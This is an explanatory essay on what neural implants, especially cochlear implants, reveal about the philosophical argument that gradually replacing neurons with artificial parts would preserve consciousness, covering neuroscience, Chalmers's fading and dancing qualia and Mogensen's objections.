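# What Neural Implants Show About Replacing Parts of the Brain with Artificial Ones

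## The nervous system, neural implants and the idea of replacing a brain

A neural prosthesis is a device that records from or stimulates the nervous system to restore a lost function. The most familiar example is the cochlear implant, which gives many deaf people usable hearing. Retinal implants give some blind people limited sight, and deep brain stimulation eases the symptoms of movement disorders such as Parkinson's disease. Other devices record from the brain and turn the recordings into movements of a robotic arm or into synthetic speech. *Advances in neuroprostheses* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2026) explains that most neural prostheses work by bypassing a damaged circuit.

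Philosophers have long imagined replacing a brain's neurons with artificial parts, a few at a time, until none are left, and have argued about whether the mind would survive. Schneider and Mandik (2018), in *How Philosophy of Mind Can Shape the Future*, ask whether a person could survive the total replacement of the nervous system by neural prosthetics. Their thought experiment starts with an internet connection added to the retina and extra circuitry for working memory, and ends a little over two centuries later with a mind that runs on silicon. Today's implants resemble the first steps in this process, but whether they are depends on what an implant does and what it leaves to the surrounding tissue. Answering that requires some biology.

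### How neurons signal

The human brain contains about 86 billion neurons, according to Hove and Martinez in *Neurons*, and each receives signals from thousands of others. Kelly's *Neurons and Glia* describes a neuron's three main parts. Branching dendrites collect incoming signals, the cell body holds the nucleus and the machinery for building proteins, and a single extension, the axon, carries the neuron's own signal away. Axons range in length from a fraction of a centimetre to more than a metre.

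The signal is electrical, and the figures here come from the Queensland Brain Institute's *Action potentials and synapses*. At rest, the inside of a neuron is at about −70 millivolts relative to the outside. Input from other neurons opens channels in the cell's membrane, letting charged particles (ions) flow through. Excitatory inputs raise the voltage, say from −70 to −65, and inhibitory inputs hold it down. In an intact brain, a neuron in effect adds up hundreds of these inputs and fires only if the total brings the voltage to around −50 millivolts. It then sends an action potential, or spike, down the axon as a pulse lasting about a millisecond.

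At the end of the axon, the spike reaches a synapse, the junction with the next cell. There it causes the axon to release a chemical called a neurotransmitter, which crosses a gap 20 to 40 nanometres wide and binds to receptors on the other side. Those receptors open channels, and the flow of ions through them turns the signal back into an electrical one. Different neurons release different neurotransmitters, which is why some neurons excite their targets and others inhibit them.

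On the simplest description, a neuron converts a pattern of arriving signals into a pattern of departing ones. An artificial duplicate, meaning a device that does everything functionally relevant that the replaced neuron would have done, would have to match at least that. But this description leaves out the support cells around neurons, called glia. One kind of glial cell, the astrocyte, regulates the ions around neurons, supplies them with nutrients and helps control the formation of new connections.

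It also leaves out that the conversion changes with use. Plasticity is lasting change in the strength or arrangement of neural connections in response to activity or injury. The best-studied form is long-term potentiation, in which activity at a synapse strengthens it for a long time. *Long-term potentiation* (Abraham, Bliss and colleagues, 2024) reviews fifty years of this research and traces it to two 1973 papers that described the effect in rabbits after repeated bursts of stimulation to a bundle of nerve fibres. Researchers later found that the effect could last up to about a year in rats, and that an opposite process, long-term depression, weakens synapses. Whether a synapse strengthens or weakens can depend on the precise timing of the spikes on either side of it.

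The 1973 papers left open whether animals use this in ordinary life, but there is now substantial evidence that they do. In one experiment that Abraham and colleagues describe, mice practised staying on a rotating rod. Synapses became denser between the cells in two motor areas that had been active during practice, but only in the mice that learnt the task. This complicates the idea of replacing neurons. A part that copied a neuron's responses perfectly on the day of the operation, but never changed, would gradually stop being a duplicate because the neuron would have kept changing.

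### From sound and light to the cortex

Neurons in the brain respond to voltages and chemicals, but most signals from the outside world come in other forms, such as light and sound. Sense organs convert these into nerve signals, a process called transduction.

As Blumenrath explains in *How Hearing Works*, sound waves shake the eardrum, and three tiny bones pass the vibration to the cochlea, a fluid-filled spiral in the inner ear. An elastic strip called the basilar membrane runs the length of the spiral. It is narrow and stiff at the entrance and wider and looser at the far end, so high notes shake the entrance end and low notes the far end. Rows of hair cells sit on the membrane. When it moves, fine projections on these cells bend, opening channels that let ions rush in. The hair cell then excites a fibre of the auditory nerve. Each fibre serves one stretch of the membrane, so the nerve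 carries a map of frequency.

Quimby, Wei and colleagues (2023) report in *Signal processing and stimulation potential within the ascending auditory pathway* that the cochlea can register a change within microseconds of a sound's onset, and that listeners can tell apart tones that differ in frequency by 0.2 per cent. The cochlea encodes frequency partly by which position along its membrane responds. Below about 3 kilohertz, nerve fibres also time their spikes to a fixed point in each cycle of the sound wave, so the brain receives information about timing as well as place.

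The auditory nerve ends in the brainstem, before any part of the brain where hearing might become conscious. It ends in the cochlear nucleus, where several types of cell each encode a different component of the signal. From there the signal goes to the superior olivary complex, where input from the two ears meets for the first time and small differences between them indicate where a sound came from. The inferior colliculus, in the midbrain, combines these results with one another and with information from outside hearing. The signal then goes to the thalamus, a relay near the centre of the brain that sharpens the tuning further. It then reaches the auditory cortex, on the brain's outer surface, where cells respond to more complicated properties such as harmonics and changes in loudness. Signals also travel the other way, from the cortex down to the brainstem and from the brainstem to the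 cochlea.

Vision has a similar layout, except that much of the processing happens inside the eye. Photoreceptors (rods and cones) convert light into electrical signals, which pass to bipolar cells and then to retinal ganglion cells, whose axons form the optic nerve. *Retinal Ganglion Cells* (Kim, Mahroo and colleagues, 2021) reports about 126 million photoreceptors and about 1.2 million ganglion cells. With about a hundred times fewer outputs than inputs, the retina cannot send the brain a point-by-point copy of the image. Instead, at least 18 types of ganglion cell extract contrast, colour, motion, flicker and other features and send this information in parallel. Many of these cells compare the light at the centre of a small patch with the light in the ring around it. "ON" cells fire faster when the centre brightens, and "OFF" cells when it darkens. The signals travel along the optic nerve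 to the thalamus and then on to the primary visual cortex, where some cells respond to edges at a particular angle and others to movement in a particular direction (Blumenrath, *A Look Inside Vision*).

Neither hearing nor seeing happens in a single place, and a device that replaces one stage passes its output to all the later ones. Engineers have preferred the early stages partly because the nervous system encodes a signal more elaborately the further it travels, which makes it harder for an electrode to reproduce that encoding. Quimby and colleagues conclude that current methods cannot accurately convey a sound's frequencies at the higher levels of the auditory pathway. Devices that stimulate the cochlear nucleus, the first stage after the nerve, generally give poorer hearing than devices in the cochlea.

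### Electrodes and the three main devices

Nearly all current implants that stimulate the nervous system do it with electricity. A neuron fires when the voltage across its membrane crosses a threshold, regardless of what caused the voltage to change, so an electrode can make a neuron fire by injecting current into the surrounding tissue.

Electrical stimulation is cruder than natural signalling in two respects. First, the current spreads, and the review *Ultrasound-Assisted multimodal neuromodulation via nanosystems* notes that clinical stimulation excites every type of neuron near the electrode. In the retina, this can activate ON and OFF cells together, which light on a healthy retina would not do, as Tong, Meffin and colleagues (2020) point out in *Stimulation Strategies for Improving the Resolution of Retinal Prostheses*. Second, according to *Effects of central nervous system electrical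 stimulation on non-neuronal cells*, the current is most likely to trigger a spike at the axon terminals, where the threshold is lowest. A spike that starts there does not result from the neuron integrating its inputs.

A cochlear implant does a job that the lost hair cells used to do. An external processor splits sound into frequency bands, and a row of electrodes inside the cochlea stimulates the auditory nerve directly. The implant sits at the start of the neural pathway and relies on a working nerve and every later stage up to the cortex.

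A retinal implant is an array of electrodes placed at the back of the eye in people whose photoreceptors have died. Some designs sit on the inner surface of the retina and mainly stimulate the ganglion cells. Others sit beneath the retina, near where the photoreceptors were, and stimulate the bipolar cells, which leaves more of the processing to living tissue.

Deep brain stimulation, most often used to treat Parkinson's disease, sends pulses of current through electrodes implanted well below the cortex. The current alters the activity of the existing circuit. The implant does not replace missing cells or form part of a sensory pathway.

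### Minds, materials and gradual replacement

Neural implants interest philosophers of mind largely because it is not obvious whether minds need living neurons, and the two camps relevant here disagree about this.

Functionalism is the view that something is a mental state because of the role it plays, meaning what causes it and what it causes. The usual example is pain. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Multiple Realizability* describes pain, on this view, as whatever internal state results from injury and leads to the belief that one is hurt, the desire for relief, and behaviour such as crying out or nursing the wound. Anything that fills this role is pain, just as anything that catches mice in the right way is a mousetrap. Functionalists therefore care about a system's functional organization, the pattern of causal relations among its parts, inputs and outputs, whatever the parts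 are.

The main argument for functionalism is multiple realizability, the claim that physically different systems can produce the same kind of mental state. The philosopher Hilary Putnam used it in 1967 to argue against colleagues who held that each kind of mental state is identical to a kind of brain state. He observed that mammals, birds, reptiles and octopuses all seem able to feel pain, though their nervous systems differ greatly. If pain were identical to one physical state, all of these animals would have to share that state, and so would any other possible creature that could feel pain, including a silicon robot. Putnam thought this was almost certainly false.

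The animals and the robot do not support the argument equally, though. An octopus is a real creature, but it too has neurons, and the robot that lacks them is imaginary. A neural implant might help the argument because it is real, non-living material working inside a real nervous system. How much it helps depends on whether mental states depend on the job it does or only receive input from it.

Functionalism allows for substrate independence, the claim that a mind does not require any particular material, such as living neurons. But it does not guarantee substrate independence, because the right organization might be so intricate that only living neurons can carry it. Functionalists also need not think that this organization is computation, although many do. Those who do are the most comfortable with the idea of a digital mind, which is a mind that runs on a computer, whether copied from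 a brain or built from scratch. Schwitzgebel (2026), in *AI and Consciousness*, records the standard objection to their view, which is that a computer model of a hurricane gets nobody wet. They usually answer that minds are unlike hurricanes because computing is what a mind essentially does.

Biological naturalism is the philosopher John Searle's view that consciousness is a biological phenomenon, which brains cause through their particular physical powers, much as stomachs cause digestion. Searle did not rule out conscious artefacts, but he said that running the right program would not be enough to make one conscious. The philosopher Evan Thompson and the neuroscientist Anil Seth hold related views that tie consciousness more closely to life. They connect it with the way organisms continually rebuild their own parts and keep themselves distinct from their surroundings. Schwitzgebel objects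 that nobody has properly explained why a system that does not maintain itself could not be conscious, and adds that a robot might be able to maintain itself. Still, he thinks the biological view could be true.

The dispute matters in practice because of uploading, the imagined transfer of a person's mind to a computer. In the version Schneider and Mandik describe, a machine scans the brain, probably destroying it, and builds a software model precise enough to think and behave as the original did. Many people suspect that this would make a copy and kill the patient. Gradual replacement can seem gentler. Surgeons replace one neuron with an artificial duplicate that responds to its neighbours exactly as the neuron would have. The person notices nothing and behaves as before. The surgeons continue, neuron by neuron, until the whole brain is artificial, and the person at the end still talks,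 remembers and reports experiences just as the person at the start did. David Chalmers has argued from a case of this kind that the experiences would also survive.

A cochlear implant can help a listener follow a conversation, but it does so together with the auditory nerve, brainstem, thalamus and cortex, which are all living tissue that can adapt. Such listeners are sometimes cited as proof that we have already begun replacing the brain with artificial parts. When an implant restores a function, how much of the work has the artificial part taken over, and does that tell us anything about replacing the rest of the brain?

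## The gradual replacement argument, premise by premise

One of the earliest versions of the scenario was about meaning rather than experience. In 1980 Searle argued that understanding, like consciousness, takes more than running the right program. Pylyshyn (1980), in *The ‘causal power’ of machines*, replied by imagining computer chips gradually replacing a person's brain cells while the person went on talking exactly as before. If Searle was right, Pylyshyn said, the person would eventually stop meaning anything by the words, which would become mere noises from the circuits. He found this astonishing and took it as a reason to reject Searle's view.

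Several philosophers took up the scenario, including Cuda in *Against neural chauvinism* (1985), whose title refers to the prejudice that only neurons can support a mind. Later writers usually discuss the version in Chalmers's *Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia* (1995), which is about consciousness. Qualia are the felt qualities of experience, such as the way red looks or a headache hurts. Mogensen tries to defeat Chalmers's argument in *How to resist the Fading Qualia Argument* (2025), but calls it perhaps the strongest argument for the substrate independence of consciousness.

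### What it takes to have the same organization

Chalmers's argument depends on an exact definition of functional organization. It consists of a number of components, a set of possible states for each component, and a set of dependency relations. These relations fix how each component's state depends on the earlier states of all the components and on outside inputs, and how the system's outputs depend on those states.

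A toy system might have two components, A and B, each of which can be on or off. A comes on when a signal arrives from outside, B comes on a moment after A, and the system produces an output whenever B is on. Two neurons, two electrical relays, or two people raising their hands could implement this organization.

The same brain has many such organizations, depending on how finely one divides it. Dividing it into only the two hemispheres would leave out nearly everything. Chalmers therefore requires enough detail to determine everything the system is disposed to do, and thinks the level of individual neurons is probably sufficient. He also requires the two systems being compared to be in corresponding states at the same time. Otherwise, a person's sleeping twin might count as having the same organization without having the same experiences. Two systems that meet both conditions are functional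 isomorphs.

Chalmers argues for organizational invariance, the claim that any functional isomorph of a conscious system has exactly the same kind of experiences as the original. He accepts that one can coherently imagine an isomorph with no experiences, but claims that the laws of nature rule it out, much as they rule out travelling faster than light, which is also easy to imagine.

### The four premises

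The argument assumes that an isomorph made of silicon has no experience, and then asks how the experience could have been lost on the way from the living brain to the silicon one. It has four premises:

1. An artificial duplicate of a neuron is possible.
2. Replacing neurons with artificial duplicates leaves functional organization and behaviour unchanged.
3. Experience would not vanish suddenly at a single replacement.
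4. Experience would not fade while a rational, conscious person went on reporting it as vivid.

If all four are true, and experience can't disappear in any other way, then the person still has vivid experiences when the last neuron has been replaced.

In Chalmers's version, the first chip has transducers that convert the electrical and chemical signals arriving at the cell into digital ones and convert the chip's results back. When a second chip replaces a neighbouring neuron, the two chips can communicate digitally, so they no longer need transducers between them. As the artificial region grows, biochemical mechanisms remain only at its edges, and in the end they play no essential role anywhere. If glial cells turn out to matter, the surgeons treat them as components and replace them too.

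In 1995, Chalmers supported premise 1 (the possibility of a duplicate) by appealing to prosthetics. He wrote that artificial arms and legs already existed, that artificial eyes were foreseeable, and that he saw no reason in principle why there could not be an artificial neuron. The step to an artificial neuron is large, because an artificial eye can succeed by giving the visual system a usable input, whereas an artificial neuron has to be a full duplicate, plasticity included. Some philosophers and biologists doubt that anything other than a neuron could do this.

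Premise 2 (unchanged organization and behaviour) adds little to premise 1, because a chip that altered the organization of the brain around it would by definition not be a duplicate. Searle once suggested that silicon replacement might gradually paralyse the patient. Chalmers answered that such a patient would no longer be an isomorph, so the case would not bear on organizational invariance. That answer protects the principle, but it also means nearly all of the engineering difficulty lies in premise 1.

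### Sudden loss

Chalmers illustrates the remaining premises by imagining himself at a basketball game. Fans are shouting, the players wear bright red and yellow, the air smells of junk food, and he has a throbbing headache. Robot, his silicon isomorph, is at the far end of the series of replacements. It takes in the same scene and behaves as he does but, by assumption, experiences nothing.

Chalmers finds it close to bizarre that experience could stay complete until one particular replacement and then disappear. Any cut-off point would be arbitrary, and someone could make a whole field of experience blink on and off by switching between the crucial neuron and its chip. If the neuron itself were replaced bit by bit, exchanging a few molecules could determine whether the experience was there. He argues that known fundamental laws do not work like this, because in them one quantity depends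 continuously on another.

Sebastián and Martínez challenged this in 2024 with an equation in which a tiny change could make vividness collapse. As Mogensen presents their proposal, the vividness of experience, H, changes over time at the rate LH + H³ − H⁵, where L is the number of active neurons on some suitable scale. Vividness can settle only at levels where this rate is zero. While L is above −1/4, there is a stable level well above zero, which drops only to about 0.71 as L falls to −1/4. Just below −1/4, vividness can settle only at zero, so losing one more neuron could make it fall from about 0.71 to zero.

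Under the equation, a small cause can produce a collapse without breaking any continuous law. But Mogensen points out that Sebastián and Martínez give no positive reason to think that experience obeys it. He adds that H still passes through every value on its way down, and that we can't tell from the equation alone whether this takes a moment or a long time. Chalmers similarly said in 1995 that sensitive systems of this kind lead back to fading. Premise 3 survives this objection, though it rests on an analogy with other laws of nature, not on any observation of consciousness.

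### Joe, and whether he is ill

If experience does not disappear all at once, it presumably fades as the replacements proceed. Chalmers calls the person halfway through the replacements Joe. Where the original spectator saw bright red, Joe sees a tepid pink, and many distinct shades look the same to him. He hears the roar of the crowd as a distant rumble and feels the headache as a mild twinge. Yet Joe is a functional isomorph of the original spectator, so he exclaims about the brilliant uniforms, complains about the noise, and can still tell apart every shade that the original could.

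Joe is therefore wrong about almost everything he is experiencing, and nothing could correct him. Chalmers thinks we have good reason to doubt that such a person could exist. In every familiar case, a conscious person who is rational and paying attention can form roughly accurate judgements about their own experience. As someone falls asleep, their experience fades, but their abilities fade too, and they do not insist that they are wide awake.

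Searle described a different halfway case, in which the patient knows that something is wrong. Asked what the doctors are holding up, the patient wants to cry out that everything has gone dark, but hears their own voice calmly reporting a red object. Chalmers replies that no part of the brain could be having this horrified thought. The remaining neurons are doing exactly what they would have done in a healthy brain that was enjoying the game, and Searle presumably would not say that the silicon is having the thought. Unless beliefs can be independent of everything happening in the brain, Joe has no hidden awareness of his situation. This reply seems right to me only about beliefs, and it leaves open the possibility that Joe is simply mistaken.

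The philosopher Ned Block, who thinks consciousness depends on the brain's biology, accepts that Joe would be mistaken but denies that this is a problem. As Mogensen reports the objection, Joe is in a natural sense ill, because the processes people use to recognise their own experiences are malfunctioning in him. Chalmers says Joe has no "functional pathology" because his functional organization matches a healthy person's. Block objects that defining health this way begs the question, since the argument is meant to establish that functional organization settles everything about experience.

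Chalmers discussed pathology before Block made his charge, and he was answering a slightly different worry. Some people who have gone blind insist that they can see (Anton syndrome), so massive error about experience does seem to occur. Chalmers responds that these patients confabulate and that their ability to form beliefs is damaged, whereas Joe reasons as well as anyone. This distinguishes Joe from the patients but does not answer Block, because a person could reason flawlessly and still lack access to the facts about their own experience.

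Chalmers could drop the word "pathology" and rely only on the track record of introspection. But that track record comes entirely from cases in which experience and function change together, as when someone falls asleep. Joe's experience changes while his functioning stays the same, and nobody has ever observed a case like that. Mogensen agrees that the assumptions about introspection need a firmer basis, but he also thinks something bizarre is clearly going on in Joe's case and would not be surprised if someone repaired the argument. Premise 4 is a reasonable guess about an unfamiliar case, but someone who already favours a biological view has little reason to accept it.

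### Dancing qualia

Even if the fading argument works, it shows only that a silicon isomorph has experiences. The isomorph might still see blue where the original sees red. Chalmers tries to rule this out with a second argument, called dancing qualia.

Suppose the silicon isomorph does see blue, and that the replacement happens in ten equal stages. Red and blue are too different for ten unnoticeable steps to lead from one to the other, so at least one stage must noticeably change experience while replacing no more than a tenth of the brain. Now suppose the original person has the silicon circuit responsible for that change installed as a backup, next to the neural circuit that does the same job, with a switch that selects which one is in use. As someone flips the switch back and forth, the person stares at the apple on the desk. Their experience of it alternates between red and blue, but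 they notice no change.

Chalmers argues that if our experience could change without our noticing, this might be happening to all of us now. The molecules in a brain are always changing while their functions stay the same, so if experience depended on such details, the colours we see might be changing unnoticed. A biological naturalist can answer that a neuron is still a neuron after its molecules are replaced, whereas a chip is not a neuron at all. Chalmers sees no principled reason to draw the line between neurons and chips.

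Chalmers originally thought the dancing qualia argument was the stronger of his two, but Mogensen reports, without giving the reason, that he has since come to prefer the fading version. At least one objection applies to dancing qualia and not to Joe. In *Let's Dance!*, van Heuveln, Dietrich and Oshima (1998) accuse Chalmers of confusing a change of experience with an experience of change. Before the switch, one physical system is seeing red, and after it, a partly different system is seeing blue. It does not follow that either system experiences the transition, which would plausibly require the second to remember how things looked to the first. Joe does not have to compare anything, because his mistake is about the experience he is having now.

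Another objection applies to both versions. In *Chalmers's Fading/Dancing Qualia and Self-Knowledge*, Schwitzgebel (2010) offers a deliberately simple model of introspection. A module near the front of the brain does the introspecting, using signals from the visual cortex at the back. If someone alters the back of the brain so that experience changes but the signals to the front do not, it is no surprise that introspection misses the change. He uses the model against dancing qualia, but Joe's introspection would also receive unchanged signals.

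### A way between sudden loss and fading

Mogensen grants Chalmers's assumptions about introspection but disputes the inference. Premises 3 and 4 rule out two ways of losing experience. The conclusion follows only if there is no third way, and Mogensen proposes one that depends on vagueness.

The brains in the series run from X₁, the untouched original, to Xₙ, which is Robot, and E is the original vivid experience of the game. The person definitely has E early in the series and definitely has no experience late in it. In between, it is indeterminate whether they have E, but they definitely have no other experience, such as a washed-out version of the game. On this account, Joe does not see pink, and there is no fact about whether he is having the full experience or none.

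The proposal is natural for someone who thinks that an experience is a pattern of activity in neural tissue, just as water is the liquid form of H₂O and not of any other molecule. Evidence suggests that conscious experience involves activity coordinated across much of the brain. Mogensen uses the neuroscientist Stanislas Dehaene's description of this activity, though Dehaene himself sees no obstacle to artificial consciousness. Gradual replacement preserves the overall pattern but reduces how much of it is brain activity, and the phrase "brain activity" has no sharp boundary. Mogensen compares this to a bronze statue of Aristotle whose admirers gradually replace the bronze with gold. At some point it becomes indeterminate whether there is a bronze of Aristotle on the pedestal, but the statue never becomes a bronze of anyone else.

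One standard theory of vagueness makes this more exact. Suppose the reasonable boundaries for "brain" are spread evenly between 30 and 70 per cent living neurons. A system with 80 per cent living neurons is above all of them, so it is simply true that it is a brain. A system with 50 per cent counts as a brain under half of them, so it is true to a middling degree that it is one. Each replacement lowers that degree very slightly. No single replacement takes the person from definitely having E to definitely lacking it, and a definitely conscious person is never wrong about their experience at any stage.

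Joe may still say, wrongly, that he is definitely conscious. Mogensen does not think this should trouble us. Anyone who denies organizational invariance already accepts that Robot would say the same thing. There are also no agreed cases of borderline consciousness, so Joe's claim doesn't contradict anything we know about what people in that condition say.

Many philosophers, including Chalmers, find it hard to believe that consciousness could have borderline cases. Mogensen answers that conscious animals evolved in small steps from organisms that presumably were not conscious, and that it is hard to believe consciousness began at a sharp first moment. He also thinks that insisting on a sharp boundary comes close to begging the question, because if consciousness is a kind of brain activity, it should be as vague as brain activity.

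Some philosophers think every vague word has a sharp boundary that we cannot discover. If they are right, one replacement really does end the experience. Mogensen argues that even this would not be absurd. If you write "Teru is wearing brightly colored yellow socks" repeatedly, pressing more lightly each time until nothing appears on the page, the writing fades, but the socks it describes stay bright yellow for as long as the sentence can be read. An experience might likewise go on representing bright uniforms while whatever carries it degrades, until the experience ends. People find it difficult to attend to the carrier rather than what it represents, so it would not be strange if Joe failed to notice the degradation. This directly challenges premise 3, and I think it does so more convincingly than the equation, because it explains how a gradual process could cause an abrupt loss.

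The order of replacement raises a harder problem. Suppose the surgeons replace all the neurons that carry visual information before touching any others. If Joe then lost his visual experience but still heard, smelled and felt as before, he would be blind without noticing it, which is the kind of error that premise 4 excludes. To avoid this, Mogensen needs his second assumption, holism, the view that the parts of a person's experience are conscious only because they belong to a conscious whole. On this view, the neurons for hearing do not produce conscious sound by themselves, so there is no stage at which Joe definitely has sound without sight. Holism still allows people with damage to the visual cortex to have experience, because their brains form a whole from which visual information is missing. Joe's case is different because his silicon still contributes that information.

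Holism is controversial, but Chalmers himself accepts it, with some caveats. Others reject it because they think activity in a small region at the back of the brain is enough for visual experience. Mogensen points out that such local activity need not be available for a person to report, so this reason for rejecting holism also casts doubt on premise 4. He allows that there may be other reasons to reject holism. His argument does not show that silicon brains would lack experience, and it implies that there may be no fact about whether someone chatting happily about a basketball game is experiencing anything. But a biological naturalist who is willing to accept this unwelcome implication can accept all four premises and still reject the conclusion.

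### How far the conclusion reaches

Even if the argument succeeds, organizational invariance is only the conditional claim that if something is a functional isomorph of a conscious system, it has the same experiences. Mogensen notes that the principle could be true even if nothing without neurons could be an isomorph of a brain. Chalmers accepts this, and says that if silicon could not duplicate what a neuron does, silicon systems would be irrelevant to the principle. So the principle applies to silicon systems that anyone could build only if premise 1 is also true.

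Chalmers extends the principle to some strange isomorphs, including a brain whose neurons have been replaced by tiny people passing signals, and then a single person who does all their work and keeps the records on paper. He thinks the resulting system would have experiences, provided the causal organization survives. This matters for uploading, because a brain simulated on an ordinary computer is closer to one worker with many records than to a network of separate artificial neurons. Critics of functionalism regard such cases as absurd. Chalmers replies that it is just as surprising that a hundred billion neurons produce experience.

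The principle does not apply to an AI system that behaves like a person but has a different internal organization. A program could hold a convincing conversation without components that correspond to a brain's neurons, and no series of replacements that preserved the brain's organization would turn a person into such a program. The program might be conscious for some other reason, since Chalmers's argument does not identify which features of the brain's organization produce experience. Butlin and colleagues concluded in a 2023 expert report, cited by Mogensen, that conscious AI systems could realistically be built in the near term if consciousness requires only the right causal relations. Applying that conclusion to a particular system requires a theory of which causal relations are the right ones, and the gradual replacement argument does not provide one.

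### What implants could test

Clinical evidence bears most directly on premise 1, because researchers can compare what a device does with what the lost tissue did. The closer the match, the more credible artificial duplicates become, although failure with today's technology would not show that they are impossible.

Premise 2 is harder to test. To confirm it, a surgeon would have to replace healthy tissue with a device and find that nothing had changed. But people receive implants because something has already gone wrong, and the operation is meant to change how they function.

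For premise 3, when a patient's experience survives a small replacement, this shows only that this particular replacement did not end it. The result also does not favour Chalmers over Mogensen. A brain with a few artificial parts is still clearly a brain, so both would expect the patient to have full experiences.

Premise 4 is the hardest to test. Chalmers imagines running the switching experiment on himself and predicts that he would report a constant red and become more convinced that he was right. But he would give the same report even if his experience had changed, because the two circuits have the same effects on the rest of his brain. Patients can provide indirect evidence by showing how well people detect changes in their own experience when an implant or injury does alter brain function.

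## Cochlear implants: what the device supplies and what the listener learns

Of the devices that surgeons routinely implant, the cochlear implant comes closest to taking over the job of particular cells, the hair cells of the inner ear, so it is a natural first test of premise 1, the possibility of an artificial duplicate. It is the most used neural prosthesis in the world, according to *Acoustic simulation of cochlear implant sound to approximate the perceptual experience* (Kopsch, Plontke and Rahne, 2025). *Treating Hearing Loss* (Zeng, Qi and colleagues, 2025) reports that more than a million people have received one since the 1980s. Tracing a single sound through the device shows how much of the hair cells' job it does.

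### From a vowel to a train of pulses

Suppose a man says the vowel "ee", as in "see", and his vocal folds open and close 120 times a second. They produce harmonics, which are sounds at 120 hertz and every multiple of it (240, 360, 480 and so on). His mouth and throat strengthen the harmonics near 300 and 2,300 hertz. Listeners identify the vowel mainly from those two peaks, and they hear the pitch of his voice from the spacing of the harmonics.

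One of the most common coding strategies for turning sound into pulses is the advanced combination encoder (ACE), which *Speech and music source separation for cochlear implant users* describes step by step. A microphone picks up the vowel, and the processor samples it 16,000 times a second. An automatic gain control then reduces the difference between loud and quiet sounds, because the range of currents between barely audible and uncomfortably loud is narrow.

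Next, a filter bank splits the sound into frequency bands, typically 22, with one electrode for each. *Place and Temporal Cues in Cochlear Implant Pitch and Melody Perception* describes a version in which the eight lowest bands are centred about 122 hertz apart, from 245 to 1,101 hertz, and the higher bands are wider. The vowel's lower peak, at 300 hertz, falls between the centres of the two lowest bands and shows up in both. The eight lowest bands are each about 245 hertz wide and the man's harmonics are 120 hertz apart, so each band takes in at least two harmonics and cannot separate them.

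The processor then extracts the envelope of each band, which is the slow rise and fall in its strength without the rapid oscillation underneath. For "ee", the envelopes are high in the bands around the two peaks and low elsewhere, which is enough to identify the vowel. The envelope also carries some information about the voice's pitch. Two harmonics in the same band alternately reinforce and cancel each other 120 times a second, so the envelope rises and falls at that rate. But Younan, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming the Challenge of Singing Among Cochlear Implant Users*, explain that the fluctuations most useful for recognising speech lie between 2 and 50 hertz, and that not all users reliably perceive much faster ones.

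At each moment, ACE uses only the strongest of the 22 bands, typically eight. It compresses their envelopes to fit between the weakest current the patient can hear and the strongest that is still comfortable, levels that an audiologist has set for each electrode.

Each chosen electrode then delivers a pulse whose size depends on the envelope. *A computational study to model the effect of electrode-to-auditory nerve fiber distance* gives the usual clinical rate as 900 pulses a second on each channel. In its simulation, each pulse is 25 microseconds of current in one direction and 25 in the other. The electrodes take turns, and eight channels together produce 7,200 pulses a second. Electrodes deep in the cochlea carry the low bands and those near the entrance carry the high ones, roughly matching the nerve's own frequency map. The pulses make nearby nerve fibres fire, and the nerve and brain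 process the signal from there.

### Information lost on the way

A healthy human cochlea has roughly 3,500 inner hair cells, which supply most of the brain's information about sound, and around 30,000 nerve fibres. A modern implant has 12 to 24 electrodes, which do not work independently because the current from each one spreads and excites fibres near its neighbours.

In 2001, Lendra Friesen and colleagues varied the number of active electrodes while implant users listened to speech. The users' understanding of speech stopped improving at about seven to ten electrodes. People with normal hearing, listening to a simulation of an implant, kept improving up to 20 channels. Since they could use the extra channels, implant users were probably limited by the connection between the electrodes and the nerve.

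The implant also loses most of the timing information that healthy nerve fibres carry by firing in step with the sound wave. An electrode that fires 900 times a second pulses about every 1.1 milliseconds, which is too slow to follow the vowel's upper peak, where each cycle lasts about 0.4 milliseconds. The pulses could follow slower waves, but the processor keeps their rate constant whatever the sound. *Within-electrode temporal envelope processing predicts multi-channel speech outcomes* notes that this often sacrifices fine timing to preserve the envelope.

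Signals often reach the wrong part of the cochlea as well. The row of electrodes usually stops short of the far end, where a healthy ear registers the lowest notes, so an electrode that carries a low frequency band may stimulate fibres that used to respond to a higher one.

Pitch perception suffers most. Younan and colleagues report that adult users typically need a difference of about three semitones, or 19 per cent in frequency, to tell two notes apart, whereas Quimby and colleagues put the limit for healthy hearing at 0.2 per cent. Most tunes move by one or two semitones at a time, so many of their steps are too small for a typical implant user to detect. Users also confuse instruments from different families and tend to hear several simultaneous notes as one. They hear rhythm fairly well, because it depends on the envelope.

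People with normal hearing listen to themselves as they sing and continually adjust their pitch. According to Younan and colleagues, people with implants make this correction only for errors of around six semitones, or half an octave.

The same losses affect speech, which uses pitch to mark questions, sarcasm and emotion. In one study of adult users that Younan and colleagues cite, how well users recognised emotion in a voice predicted their quality of life better than how well they understood sentences. They also report that users' accuracy on musical tests does not consistently match how much they enjoy music. Testing which sounds users can tell apart therefore does not fully show what hearing with an implant is like.

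### How well people understand speech

Most recipients can follow speech in a quiet room without lip-reading, even though little of the original signal reaches the nerve. But results vary widely. In *Reduced Visual‐Cortex Reorganization Before and After Cochlear Implantation*, Weglage, Layer and colleagues (2025) list the scores of 17 German adults who had lost their hearing after learning to speak. Six months after the processor was first fitted, they were tested on single-syllable words played at conversational volume without context. Nine of them recognised at least 70 per cent of the words. The average was 63 per cent, and individual scores ranged from 10 to 80 per cent.

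People who have been deaf longer tend to have poorer results, but the length of deafness is a weak predictor for any one person. The woman who scored 10 per cent had been deaf for 49 years, but another woman in the group scored 70 per cent after 59 years.

Background noise makes listening much harder, because separating one voice from others depends on pitch and timing cues that the implant loses. Xiaoting Cheng and colleagues at Fudan University tested children with an implant in one ear. HMP Global Learning Network's *Gene Therapy May Offer an Effective Alternative to Cochlear Implantation* reports that the children's median threshold for recognising two-syllable words was 5.3 decibels, meaning the speech had to be that much louder than the noise.

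Nearly one in five recipients has an unsatisfactory outcome, and Zeng and colleagues say the reasons remain unclear. *The rise of cochlear gene therapy* adds that even the best performers never reach the quality of natural hearing and must work harder to understand speech.

Almost all cochlear implant users come to understand speech better than they did at first. Speech is commonly unintelligible when users first hear it through the implant, as Paul, Trinh and colleagues (2025) explain in *Speech outcomes in cochlear implant users depend on visual cross-modal cortical activity*. Speech perception usually becomes functional within several months to a year. Audiologists adjust the processor during this time, but the number of electrodes and the basic coding stay the same, so most of the improvement has to come from the listener.

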